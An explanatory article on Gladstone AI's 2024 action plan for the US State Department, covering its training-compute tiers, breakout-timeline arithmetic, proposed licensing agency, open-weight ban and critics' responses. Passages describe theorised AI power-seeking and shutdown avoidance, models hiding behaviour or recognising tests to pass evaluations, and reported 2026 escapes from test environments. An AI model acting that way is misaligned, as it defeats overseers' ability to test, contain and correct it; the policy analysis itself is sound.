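# Gladstone AI's 2024 action plan for the US State Department and its training-compute tiers

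## How the report was commissioned and why it called for intervention

*Defense in Depth* (2024), by Edouard Harris, Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall, is a plan for reducing the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They wrote it under a contract with the US State Department at Gladstone AI, a four-person consultancy that briefs US officials on AI, and Gladstone published it on 11 March 2024. The plan proposes that the United States sort AI models into tiers by the computing power used to train them, license the higher tiers through a new federal agency and forbid the highest. It is not US policy, and its first page carries a notice that the authors' views do not reflect those of the State Department or the US government. Edouard Harris, the lead author, has said that the numbers in the tiers are only examples of how a regulator could calculate such limits.

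A modern AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s completes about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day, so 10,000 such chips running at full speed for 100 days would complete about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

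Frontier labs are the organisations that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Harris and colleagues count such an organisation as a frontier lab only if its research is directed at artificial general intelligence (AGI) or could plausibly lead to it. They define AGI as a system that can outperform humans in every economically and strategically relevant domain.

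### The contract and the authors

The Harris brothers had run an AI startup that went through Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley incubator. In 2020, they took OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as a sign that models would keep improving as developers made them larger, so they left the company. They told VentureBeat that they spent the next year doing safety research and briefing defence and security officials in the United States, Canada and Britain. According to the brothers' account in TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* (2024), officials at many of the early briefings agreed that the risks were significant but said another department was responsible for them.

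In late 2021 they gained the interest of the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose work includes chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Jeremie Harris briefed the bureau with Beall, then Gladstone's chief executive and a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department. In October 2022 the bureau invited bids for a report that could inform a decision on whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract. The State Department did not answer when TIME asked what it had decided.

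Accounts differ on the month in which the State Department commissioned the report. TIME, citing public records, gives November 2022. Gladstone's own announcement, quoted in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*, gives October, a month before the release of ChatGPT. GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* gives November in its introduction but quotes Jeremie Harris as saying "a month before ChatGPT". The contract may have been put out to tender in October and signed in November, but that is a guess. The authors say the work took thirteen months, and they delivered the report on 26 February 2024.

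Sources also disagree about the report's length. TIME describes the delivered document as 247 pages long. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), counted 284 pages, or 161 without the references and acknowledgements, and Ian Krietzberg of TheStreet, in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, put it at nearly 300. They may have had different versions.

A State Department official confirmed to CNN's Matt Egan that the department had commissioned the report, and repeated that it does not represent the government's views (*AI could pose 'extinction-level' threat to humans and the US must intervene*). Gladstone presents itself as independent of big technology companies and ideological groups. But Beall left the firm and, on publication day, launched a super PAC, a US political fundraising committee, to campaign for AI safety legislation.

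### The argument for intervention

The argument begins with public statements by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia that AGI could arrive by 2028. The authors acknowledged that these companies have reasons to exaggerate, but they thought the possibility was serious enough to plan for and saw two separate dangers in it.

The action plan warns of weaponization risk, meaning that people could use AI to carry out catastrophic biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or to direct swarms of armed robots. In one example, a user types a single command to bring down the North American power grid and gets a response good enough to do it. As VentureBeat noted, no system in early 2024 could do this from start to finish, though there were early signs of progress. The risk depends heavily on who has the model's weights. A lab can monitor customers who use a model on its own servers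 and cut them off, but someone who has stolen or downloaded the weights can cheaply remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copy.

The other danger is loss of control, in which an AI system becomes so capable that humans can no longer contain it. This could happen without anyone intending harm, because developers cannot yet ensure that a system's goals match their intentions, a problem known as alignment. A very competent system will find effective ways to pursue its goals, and for most goals these include gaining control over its surroundings and avoiding shutdown, since it can achieve nothing once switched off. An AGI built with current techniques might therefore act against people by default.

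Gladstone AI conceded that there is no direct empirical evidence that a future AGI would behave either dangerously or safely. It relied on theory, guided by experiments on weaker systems, and acknowledged that this method has significant limitations. Krietzberg complains that the company refers to supporting evidence without going through it. In a companion survey of the technology, Gladstone AI wrote that systems above a certain capability threshold may become hard to control, and that nobody currently knows where the threshold lies. Any limit on training compute would therefore have to serve as a safety margin, because nobody has measured the point at which systems become dangerous.

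Mowshowitz thinks the report understates the problem. It covers loss of control only through failed alignment, whereas he expects competition to push people into handing power to AI systems even if alignment succeeds. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from test environments and got into real computer systems without permission, and Anthropic made a similar disclosure within about a week (Fortune, 2026). Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring. The incidents are real examples of containment failing, though they do not settle how an AGI would behave.

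Competition between the labs makes both dangers worse. If the first company to reach AGI collects most of the economic reward, every lab has an immediate reason to build larger systems as fast as it can, but no such reason to pay for safety or security measures that earn nothing. Gladstone AI accepts that some labs pay for them anyway out of genuine concern. Spending too little on security makes it easier for a foreign state to steal a lab's weights and use them as a weapon, and a lab that spends too little on safety research may build something it cannot control. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, made a similar complaint, saying that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety.

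This is also why Gladstone did not want to rely on self-regulation. Lab executives had publicly acknowledged the dangers but were still accelerating under competitive pressure. Gladstone also distrusted evaluations, the tests labs usually run to probe a model for dangerous capabilities, because a developer who knows the questions in advance can adjust the model to pass. It is easier to teach a model to hide a dangerous behaviour than to remove it, so a clean result does not prove that the model is safe. Billy Perrigo of TIME reported in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (2024) that an expert with direct knowledge of one lab's practices believed the lab was gaming its evaluations in this way.

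More recent assessments of the labs give the authors some support. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven outside reviewers graded nine AI companies for the Future of Life Institute, and that existential safety was the weakest category across the industry. The institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, so it is not a neutral examiner. Four of the nine companies also did not complete its survey.

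The action plan acknowledged that excessive regulation could harm innovation, and that rules written for a fast-moving technology could do damage if AGI came slowly. It argued that its rules would not affect most AI work, and that tighter security would help American companies by protecting their secrets from foreign rivals. Mowshowitz found the case against self-regulation convincing but thought the plan had left out the best objections to government action, namely that governments regulate badly and that large companies learn to turn the rules to their advantage. He still preferred regulation of this general kind to doing nothing.

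The plan has five lines of effort. First, the executive branch would set up interim safeguards within one to three years, including an observatory to track AI development and controls on the supply of advanced chips. Second, the government would train its staff, define warning signs and prepare contingency plans for AI incidents. Third, it would fund safety research and develop standards. Fourth, Congress would create a licensing agency and establish civil and criminal liability. Fifth, the United States would seek to write the safeguards into international law and control the supply chain with its allies.

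### The interviews and the risk estimates

Most of the new material in the report came from conversations with more than 200 people in the US, British and Canadian governments, cloud providers, AI safety organisations and frontier labs, as well as with security and computing experts. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that the authors sought out all the main informed views, including those of sceptics of AI risk, and that at the labs they met executives and model builders as well as safety staff. The authors also held workshops at which government specialists in weapons of mass destruction tried to find faults in the analysis and recommendations.

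Edouard Harris wrote in a thread, which Mowshowitz reproduces, that the team had looked for reasons to change their minds and had "found the opposite". But the brothers had left their previous company because of these worries, and they already knew many of the people they consulted.

The lab employees spoke anonymously, and the authors also withheld their employers' names. One described a lax approach to safety at a lab that did not want to slow down. Another said that their lab expected AGI soon but lacked adequate measures to contain it. The authors also wrote that many technical staff privately judged their labs unable to withstand a sustained theft campaign by a sophisticated attacker. Edouard Harris said a running joke at one lab was that its poor security did more for the AI programmes of America's adversaries than the adversaries did themselves. Jeremie Harris told Perrigo that many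 of these people feared they would lose influence over later decisions if they spoke out. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Perrigo's requests for comment.

Mowshowitz said he had already believed most of this, but he questioned how much it should persuade anyone else. A sceptic could assume that the authors had picked the three most worried people out of 200 and printed their worst fears, in which case the quotations are not very alarming. He wanted statistics, such as the share of interviewees who thought their own lab unprepared. He also found it odd that no stolen weights had surfaced if theft was as easy as the authors suggested, and guessed that nobody had yet made a serious attempt.

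The objection is strong. Without a common set of questions and a count of the answers, the interviews show that such fears existed inside the labs but not how common they were. A later and much larger expression of concern partly fills this gap. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including senior researchers, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to Fortune (2026). The letter reflects opinion in 2026, so it provides little evidence about any one lab's security in 2023.

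The evidence for the report's most quotable numbers is even weaker. In December 2023 the authors asked a few frontier researchers for the chance that the world would end up on a path to a catastrophic AI outcome during 2024, and the answers ranged from 4% to 20%. According to Egan, the report describes the event as an AI incident that could lead to "global and irreversible effects", which is slightly different from what the researchers were asked. The authors called the estimates informal and probably subject to significant bias. Edouard Harris later said that only five to ten people had answered and that the 20% was something of an outlier, though those working on the most advanced systems had given the higher figures.

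It is hard to know which outcomes the respondents had in mind. Mowshowitz pointed out that an election result could count as global and irreversible, so an AI-driven influence campaign might qualify. No obvious catastrophe occurred in 2024, but that does not refute the estimates, since even the most pessimistic respondent gave an 80% chance of avoiding one. A 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers, cited by Fortune, found that the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of AI advances causing human extinction or something similarly severe. That question covered a worse outcome and was not confined to a single year, so neither set of figures can be used to check the other.

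Other critics objected to the report's reliance on AGI, which did not exist and which many experts doubted would ever exist. Edouard Harris recalled in 2025 that, before publication, the team had met heavy resistance behind the scenes to printing words like "extinction" and even "AGI" in the text, which they had mostly written in 2023. He did not say who had resisted. His account suggests that the language readers found extreme had already been disputed.

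David Bader, who directs the Institute for Data Science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Krietzberg that he saw both hype and "a lot of real-world threats". He thought AGI was a long way off and wanted attention for other harms, including algorithmic bias and deepfakes. Yet he liked the proposal to secure the AI supply chain and found good ideas in all five lines of effort. These views are consistent, because a government has reason to stop the theft of model weights or prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks whether or not AGI is close. The case for banning the largest training runs needs a stronger premise, because it rests mainly on the risk of losing control of AI, for which the authors had the least direct evidence.

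## The compute tiers and how their example numbers were reached

Harris and colleagues based their example compute limits on breakout timelines, because nobody has measured how much compute makes a model dangerous. A breakout timeline is the time an actor would need to train a model from scratch that matches the current best. The term resembles "breakout time" in nuclear arms control, which is how long a state would need to produce enough material for one bomb. A government would decide how much warning it needs to prepare for a new developer of dangerous AI, then limit compute so that no actor could match the leading model in less time.

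The action plan's example targets a breakout timeline of 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, under worst-case assumptions. Like the tier numbers, the 18 months is an example. The authors expected government contingency planners to work out how much lead time they needed, and regulators to set the thresholds accordingly.

### From months to chips

A simple formula gives the length of a training run:

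training time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved)

The share is always below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Analysts often assume about 40% for a large training run.

The following example does not come from the action plan. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute. Mowshowitz used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure from the forecasting site Metaculus based on an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models. In Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, a run of 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger than GPT-4's, which puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵. The two figures probably share an origin, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

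Eighteen months is about 4.7 × 10⁷ seconds. To complete 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, a cluster must sustain about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, the leading training chip of the period, has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in the number format that developers commonly used for training. At 40% of peak, it delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The cluster therefore needs roughly 1,100 H100s, and an actor with more than that could finish in under 18 months.

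This is a small number compared with the 350,000 H100s that Meta alone planned to have by the end of 2024, which in principle could do the same work in less than two days. Such a company already had many times the chips needed to do it in 18 months, so a regulator could not achieve the target by limiting new purchases. It would have to supervise how the owners of large clusters used them, and prevent everyone else from getting clusters of more than about a thousand chips.

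For a regulator, "worst-case assumptions" means assuming the fastest plausible developer. If the developer got 60% of peak speed out of the same 1,100 chips, the 18 months would shrink to 12. A regulator who assumed 100% could allow only about 450 chips for the same 18 months. If the next generation of chips were five times faster, 1,100 of them would finish in under four months, so a sensible limit would count operations per second rather than chips. The formula also ignores the time needed to gather data, hire engineers and recover from failed attempts, so a real project would probably take longer than the estimate. An underestimate is the better error if the purpose is to guarantee a minimum warning.

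### What better training methods do to the 18 months

Algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods that achieve the same capability with less compute, disrupts the calculation more than anything else. If researchers learned to reach GPT-4's level with a tenth of the operations, the run would need 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the same 1,100 chips would complete it in 1.8 months, or about 55 days. To restore the 18 months, the regulator would have to cut the permitted cluster to about 110 chips.

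Harris, Harris and Beall (2023) had described this problem before they wrote the plan. In *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories*, the companion study, they pointed out that once an algorithmic improvement becomes known, developers can apply it at no additional cost. One of their examples was FlashAttention, a more efficient way to carry out a central step in language models, which made training up to three times faster. It works mainly by wasting less of the chips' time. Gains of that sort are limited because no cluster can exceed its peak speed, but methods that reduce the number of operations needed have no such obvious limit.

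The survey also found that the compute used to train leading models was growing more than fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, the best model after 18 months would need eight times GPT-4's compute, and the 1,100-chip cluster would take 12 years to match it. A breakout timeline measured against the current best model would look very reassuring, even though GPT-4's abilities would be no harder to reproduce. The example partly avoids this problem because its target is GPT-4. A ban on much larger training runs would also keep the best lawful model near GPT-4's level, so the two targets would remain much the same.

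The formula covers only training from scratch, but someone could get a model sooner by stealing or downloading its weights. Harris and colleagues wrote in the survey that open models sometimes trailed the best proprietary ones by less than a year, and that a third party with a model's weights could adapt it for use as a weapon for a few hundred dollars. An 18-month timeline gives little warning if a comparable model is free to download after 12 months. The compute limit could therefore provide the intended warning only if developers also kept the weights secure, which is one reason the plan combines it with rules on security and publication.

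### The four tiers

The calculation above produces a limit on speed, but the tiers sort models by the total compute used to train them, whatever the size of the cluster. Each tier is a band of training compute with a set of legal duties attached. Total compute is practical for lawmakers to use because a developer can estimate it before training begins and an inspector can check it against records of chip use. LawAI, an AI law think tank, argued in comments on a draft Californian policy report that a threshold should be clear, measurable, verifiable and correlated with the risk in question. It concluded that training compute meets these criteria best, though imperfectly.

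Mowshowitz took the following example numbers from a chart in section 4.1.3.4 of the full plan. He also decided where to place the models.

| Tier | Training compute | Treatment in the example | Models of early 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Below 10²³ FLOP | No duty to check the score on MMLU, a knowledge test | – |
| Tier 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer must check the MMLU score, and 70% moves the model into Tier 3 | – |
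| Tier 3 | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP | A leak of the weights could create a significant national security risk | GPT-3.5 |
| Tier 4 | 10²⁵ FLOP and above | Too risky to develop for now, because of loss of control | GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, Inflection-2, probably Claude 3 |

Each threshold is ten times the previous one. On the illustrative cluster of 1,100 chips, a run would reach Tier 2 in less than three days, Tier 3 in 26 days and Tier 4 in eight to nine months. Training GPT-4 on the same cluster would take 18 months because its estimated compute is about twice the Tier 4 threshold. Deriving these particular thresholds from the 18-month target requires further assumptions, such as how much hardware an unlicensed actor could obtain and how efficiently it could use it. The thresholds are also exact powers of ten, which suggests that they were rounded.

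GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, is a little under halfway through Tier 3 on a logarithmic scale, or between two and three times 10²⁴ FLOP. Google's Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 are both in Tier 4. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also puts GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at the 10²⁵ level.

These placements depend partly on outside estimates, and some are more certain than others. GPT-4 would drop into Tier 3 only if the estimate of its compute were more than double the true figure. Inflection-2 exceeds the Tier 4 threshold by so little that a slight change in how its compute is counted could move it down to Tier 3. Mowshowitz only presumed that Claude 3 belonged in Tier 4.

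### The MMLU route into Tier 3

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Under the example, a Tier 2 model that answered 70% of the questions correctly would count as Tier 3, even though it was trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-3.5 scored about 70%, so the test score and the compute threshold correspond to models of roughly similar ability.

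The second route partly makes up for algorithmic progress. If a developer trained a model as good as GPT-3.5 with only 5 × 10²³ FLOP, the compute line alone would leave it in Tier 2, but the test would move it up. This works only within Tier 2, because developers of Tier 1 models would not have to check the score. A sufficiently efficient model could therefore stay in Tier 1 whatever its score. Mowshowitz's account also gives no equivalent of the 70% score for Tier 4. A model that matched GPT-4 using 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore be in Tier 3, where training is permitted with safeguards, even though the original GPT-4 was in the forbidden tier.

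A developer can calculate compute in advance but can only measure a test score once the model exists. It could begin a run under Tier 2 rules and discover at the end that it had built a Tier 3 model, perhaps without the security that Tier 3 requires. A developer hoping to stay in Tier 2 would also have a reason to train the model to fail the test. Answering exam questions is also different from being able to carry out a cyberattack, so a score of 70% is better understood as an easily obtained sign of general ability than as a measurement of danger.

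### Whether the ban began above or below GPT-4

TIME described the highest limit differently, reporting that the new agency could set it, for example, just above the compute used to train GPT-4 and Gemini. It also referred to proposed rules against training systems larger than GPT-4. The 10²⁵ FLOP limit in Mowshowitz's version is less than half the estimated compute for GPT-4, so a company could train another GPT-4 with permission under TIME's version but not under his.

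Rounding may explain part of the difference. GPT-4's compute is 10²⁵ to the nearest power of ten, so someone rounding this way might describe the line as GPT-4's level. Gladstone may also have used a lower estimate of GPT-4's compute when it wrote most of the plan in 2023. Both explanations are guesses, and neither fully accounts for "just above".

In his reply to Mowshowitz, Edouard Harris quoted TIME's sentence about the ban and called the limit in it the "Tier 3" threshold, although Mowshowitz's table places the ban in Tier 4. He may have meant the top of Tier 3, which is the same line, but that would still leave the number unsettled. Harris did not correct the figures of 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, and he called the summary good and accurate apart from the figures' status. This favours Mowshowitz's table but does not resolve the conflict with TIME. On either account, the example would have forbidden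 models substantially larger than GPT-4.

### Examples or recommendations

Harris had written to Mowshowitz mainly because Mowshowitz had treated the numbers as proposals and criticised them as much too low. Harris said that all of the numerical thresholds were "solely examples and not actual recommendations", meant to show that the plan's principles could yield a consistent set. He added that the same correction applied to most of what Ben Brooks, another commentator Mowshowitz had cited, had written about the tiers.

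Harris's reason was that the field moves quickly. Gladstone AI expected officials to spend several months digesting the plan, and any specific number might be out of date by then. For the same reason, the plan would give the agency wide freedom to make its own rules. Harris added that the plan describes the numbers as examples in several places, and that TIME had reported this correctly.

Mowshowitz accepted the correction and regretted that he and others had missed it. He still thought the authors needed to include a warning everywhere a reader might see the numbers on their own. Even then, he expected people to treat a published example as a proposal. He thought this was partly fair, because authors should choose examples they would adopt if they had to choose that day.

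Harris is right on the facts. The executive summary calls the 18-month case an "example regulatory regime" and leaves the thresholds to regulators. The plan recommends the principle behind the tiers and an agency to apply it, but not that the ban begin at 10²⁵ FLOP. But Mowshowitz is right about how people read such documents. A table of round numbers is easier to remember and repeat than a method for producing one, and three experienced authors had presumably chosen figures they considered at least defensible. Critics could fairly ask what the example would have done if Congress had copied it, but it would be unfair to report it as a firm demand by the authors, let alone by the State Department.

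### How the agency could move the lines

The plan would leave the thresholds to the Frontier AI Systems Administration (FAISA), the licensing agency it asks Congress to create. According to TIME, FAISA could raise the ceiling once there was enough evidence that the most advanced models were safe, and the government could lower it if someone discovered dangerous capabilities in existing models. The authors also hoped that a ceiling would moderate the race between developers and slow the chip industry's progress towards faster hardware. Slower hardware progress would help preserve the breakout timeline.

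Changing the warning time would also change the limits. The permitted speed in the earlier illustration would halve, to about 560 H100s, if planners decided they needed three years, and triple, to about 3,400, if six months were enough. Each algorithmic improvement shortens the time an actor needs, so the regulator has to lower the limit to keep the same warning time.

Lowering a threshold is likely to be harder than raising it. Companies would already have invested in models that the new limit would cover, and open weights that people had already downloaded could not be recalled. One reader of Mowshowitz's essay thought regulators would probably never lower a threshold, and concluded that they should set the first one lower than current methods seemed to require. Another noted that a binding limit on compute would give researchers a much stronger reason to economise on it. That would speed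 up the efficiency gains that make the limit less effective.

LawAI considers updating to be perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, because an unrevised law may soon stop covering the systems it was written for. A threshold can also prove too low if experience shows that models above it pose few or manageable risks. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) raises the more basic objection that further gains in efficiency may make FLOP thresholds less relevant to what regulators want to achieve. Frontier labs have already trained sophisticated models with less compute than earlier ones needed.

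Harris and colleagues conceded much of this in the plan. In a passage quoted by TIME, they wrote that if the trend went far enough, "it could ultimately become impractical" to contain advanced AI by controlling large concentrations of compute. They suggested that the agency could explore blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, but admitted that this might harm the American AI industry and be unfeasible. Without such a measure, the agency would have to keep lowering its thresholds to preserve the same warning time, and over time the tiers would cover smaller training runs by more developers.

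## What the licensing agency could require, forbid and punish

Harris and colleagues ask Congress to authorize FAISA to write rules and to license the development and deployment of advanced AI. The agency would enforce "responsible AI development and adoption" (RADA) safeguards, the plan's duties for developers and their suppliers. FAISA would derive these duties from the government's contingency plans, so they would probably become stricter if planners needed more warning.

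### From training plan to release

Under the example numbers, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of GPT-4's estimated compute, would be in Tier 3. TIME reports that frontier companies would need government permission to train and deploy models above a threshold of this kind. To get permission, a company would have to meet safety and security requirements for how it trains, monitors and deploys the model. It would certainly have to protect the weights from theft, which Mowshowitz took to rule out publishing them. A company that cut the run to 5 × 10²² FLOP would avoid most of these requirements, because its model would be in Tier 1. FAISA would refuse permission for a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP regardless of the company's precautions, because the example forbids Tier 4 models.

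Deciding whether to permit deployment would be harder. The Decoder's *Banning open source AI models* reports that Gladstone told regulators not to rely on tests of the finished model. It warned that developers could cheat and that current evaluations cannot cover everything a model can do or predict which abilities will emerge later. A very capable model might also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Mowshowitz suggested keeping the evaluators separate from the development team and changing the questions without telling the developers. Even then, FAISA would have to base much of its decision on the company's security and monitoring, which inspectors can check more directly.

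Mowshowitz thought the duties for Tiers 2 and 3 were mostly reasonable, provided the thresholds were right. He argued that anyone who rejects them even with the right thresholds is objecting to prior approval itself and wants the law to apply only to outcomes. Punishing a manufacturer in court after an accident works for many products, but it works less well for the harms in the plan, which could be irreversible or cost far more than the company is worth.

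### What the President could do first

A new agency would take years to set up. Harris and colleagues expected the legislation to provide long-term safeguards, starting about four years out, and feared that events would overtake an ordinary policy process, so they wanted the executive branch to act first. A new AI Observatory would evaluate threats and share information across the government. An interagency AI Safety Task Force would oversee interim RADA safeguards, which Mowshowitz found to be mostly the same system that the plan wanted Congress to enact later. Harris and colleagues said existing offices could take on some of the new bodies' functions.

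The President's legal authority to impose the interim safeguards was uncertain. The plan identifies four laws that might provide it, but says they might not apply. One is the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence.

Without such a law, the government would ask AI labs and cloud providers to adopt safeguards voluntarily, including a pause at 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about five times GPT-4's estimated compute and ten times the example threshold for Tier 4, so the voluntary limit would be much looser than the legal one. Edouard Harris said all the report's thresholds were examples, which includes this one. Mowshowitz thought the major labs would refuse to pause without much stronger evidence of danger. The report's account of competition supports him, because a lab that paused alone would fall behind. He was more hopeful about persuading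 other labs to match Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, a published commitment to add safeguards as its models become more capable.

### The ban on publishing weights

Gladstone AI urged the government to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, with prison as a possible penalty. Mowshowitz assumed that publication would be legal in Tier 1 and illegal in Tier 3, with the line somewhere in Tier 2. The Decoder noted that the ban would affect Meta, which seemed likely to publish a GPT-4-level model with Llama 3. If that model needed as much compute as GPT-4, Meta could not legally have trained it under the plan's example compute thresholds.

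Edouard Harris told TIME that open source was "overall massively positive for the world" and that the authors had spent a long time looking for alternatives to a ban. They settled on a ban because removing safeguards was so cheap and nobody could undo a release. A model that looks safe on release may become dangerous after someone fine-tunes it (trains it a little further for a new purpose). In VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*, Harris said that nobody yet knew how to determine how dangerous a person could make an open model. He wanted early controls so that developers could eventually expand open releases safely, which suggests he did not see the restriction as permanent.

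The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, accepted much of this reasoning but reached a different conclusion. According to NTIA's *Public Safety*, developers' protections for closed models do not work reliably once the weights are public. Yet NTIA's *Fact Sheet* recommended that the government monitor the risks and not restrict the open models then available. This advice does not rule out a ban on much stronger models.

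Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies was sympathetic to the authors' concern, but he asked TIME whether open-source developers would simply move to Europe. Since then, Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of strong models, so these models are available from abroad without any developers having to move. SiliconANGLE reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions against Chinese labs that release such weights.

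The same dispute continued in 2026. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that mandatory safety reviews are ineffective unless the government can ban models that fail them. It also quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who objects that weights spread around the world within minutes and that a US ban would stop only legitimate American users. Peng's objection is strongest for models published abroad. A ban could still stop an American lab from publishing its best model, but this would help only while foreign labs had no comparable model to publish.

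Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI in March 2024, criticized the policy from the perspective of open-model developers. Stability AI makes the open image generator Stable Diffusion. In its *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a response to an NTIA consultation, the company argued that open models let outsiders inspect a system for faults and let small firms build on it without paying to train their own. It put the cost of training a model with 70 billion weights at nearly $5 million and cited OpenAI's figure of $100 million for GPT-4. It also counted 78,493 variants that developers had made from 18 families of open models, and warned that direct government intervention would have a "dramatic chilling effect" on this work.

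Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, turned this into a general case against licensing and bans, without mentioning Gladstone. He conceded that open-source models carry risks because they are easy to modify and their release is irreversible. But he thought governments should restrict a general-purpose technology only when they have confident evidence of unacceptable risk and no less burdensome remedy is available. Other people can also prevent harm, for example by fixing vulnerable software or controlling the materials needed for weapons. If necessary, he would require developers to have their models tested by outsiders before release, disclose the results to government institutes and document their decision.

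The disagreement is mainly about what to do while the evidence is weak. Brooks would leave a model legal until someone showed that it was too dangerous, which avoids banning many harmless models. Harris and colleagues feared that the proof would arrive after publication, when nobody could act on it. Testing before release narrows the disagreement, but Harris and colleagues did not trust tests to find every danger, and Brooks did not want to keep a model closed merely because its risks were uncertain. His position is more convincing for models similar to those already in circulation than for a model well beyond them, where a mistake could do more damage and there is less experience to go on.

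A ban might also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) advised in comments to NTIA that the government might have to tailor its rules on open models to satisfy the amendment.

### Limits on publishing research

The constitutional problem would probably be worse for the plan's controls on research, since scientific papers are a more familiar form of speech than files of numbers. Gladstone wanted these controls because efficiency gains weaken any compute limit, and much of the relevant work happens outside the big labs. Besides FlashAttention, the plan mentions DPO, a simpler way to train a model on human preferences, and AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model work through a task by prompting itself. Licences for large training runs would not cover the people doing this work, so FAISA would need separate powers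 over them.

Mowshowitz understood the motive but thought this went too far. Some labs were already voluntarily limiting what they published. The Washington Times (2024) reports that Google DeepMind told members of Congress it was rethinking how it shared its work because of how China might use it. A company can limit its own publications without a censor, but it can't control what a university group publishes.

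### Liability and emergency powers

Gladstone also believed that if a criminal used an open model to cause harm, the law gave victims no way to hold its creator liable. It proposed a legal duty for developers to prevent accidental harm, keep their systems from breaking into other people's, protect the weights and guard against unauthorised use. A developer that has published its weights can hardly prevent unauthorised use. Mowshowitz read the proposal as a mixture of strict liability, where a victim does not have to prove carelessness, and a ban on open weights.

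Developers could choose to enter Tier 3 to gain protection from strict liability. Suppose a company has trained a Tier 2 model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. It can stay in Tier 2 if it is confident that the model is harmless, and pay for any damage if it is wrong, or it can accept the stricter safeguards of Tier 3 if it is worried. Mowshowitz thought this could be an alternative to very low compute thresholds, since developers would have to judge the danger themselves and pay for their mistakes.

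Liability works only if the developer can pay. A start-up worth $10 million stands to lose about $10 million whether its model causes $20 million of damage or $20 billion. Mowshowitz noted that the action plan does not discuss compulsory insurance, an idea he associates with the economist Robin Hanson. An insurer would have to estimate the risk in advance and charge for it. Brooks objected to liability because a developer that releases its model openly may have no clear way to comply. Courts and legislators disagree about what counts as reasonable care, and the developer has little control over what others do with its model.

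Criminal penalties would apply to the worst violations. Mowshowitz agreed that wilfully ignoring a direct order to stop should be a felony, but he worried that an offence defined as breaching "the conditions" could be too vague. A company whose staff could go to prison needs to know exactly which conditions matter.

The action plan proposed emergency powers to suspend licences, make developers halt particular capabilities or take precautions, and, in the extreme case, impose a general moratorium. A company could later sue for its economic losses if the government's action turned out to be unjustified. Mowshowitz disliked calling these emergency powers but wanted the government to be able to stop a company quickly. The right to compensation would give officials a reason to be careful, though it might also make them hesitate in a real emergency. It could also be very hard to prove afterwards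 that a system would have been harmless if left running.

### Objections to licensing itself

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that it would help China catch up. Gladstone AI accepted that its rules would hurt American companies somewhat, but thought a company should not gain an advantage by exposing everyone else to catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz agreed in principle, but he thought the example thresholds would gravely harm American competitiveness. He expected development to move mostly to Britain and other friendly countries, however.

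Edouard Harris told The Washington Times that the American lead was an illusion because others were stealing US work "on a routine basis". Theft on that scale would strengthen the case for the plan's security rules, but it would not justify banning larger training runs, since a ban would slow American labs whether or not anyone was stealing from them.

Neither answer addresses bad regulation or capture by large companies, the two objections that Mowshowitz found missing from the plan. Interest groups can rewrite a proposal before it becomes law, officials can apply it in ways its designers never intended, and later governments can extend it. Brooks describes one way large companies could benefit without lobbying. Companies that keep their models closed control who uses them, so they can comply with licensing rules much more easily than open developers can. A hard limit on compute could also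 benefit large companies. If FAISA banned new models above the limit but let existing ones stay in use, their owners would have a permanent monopoly on that level of capability.

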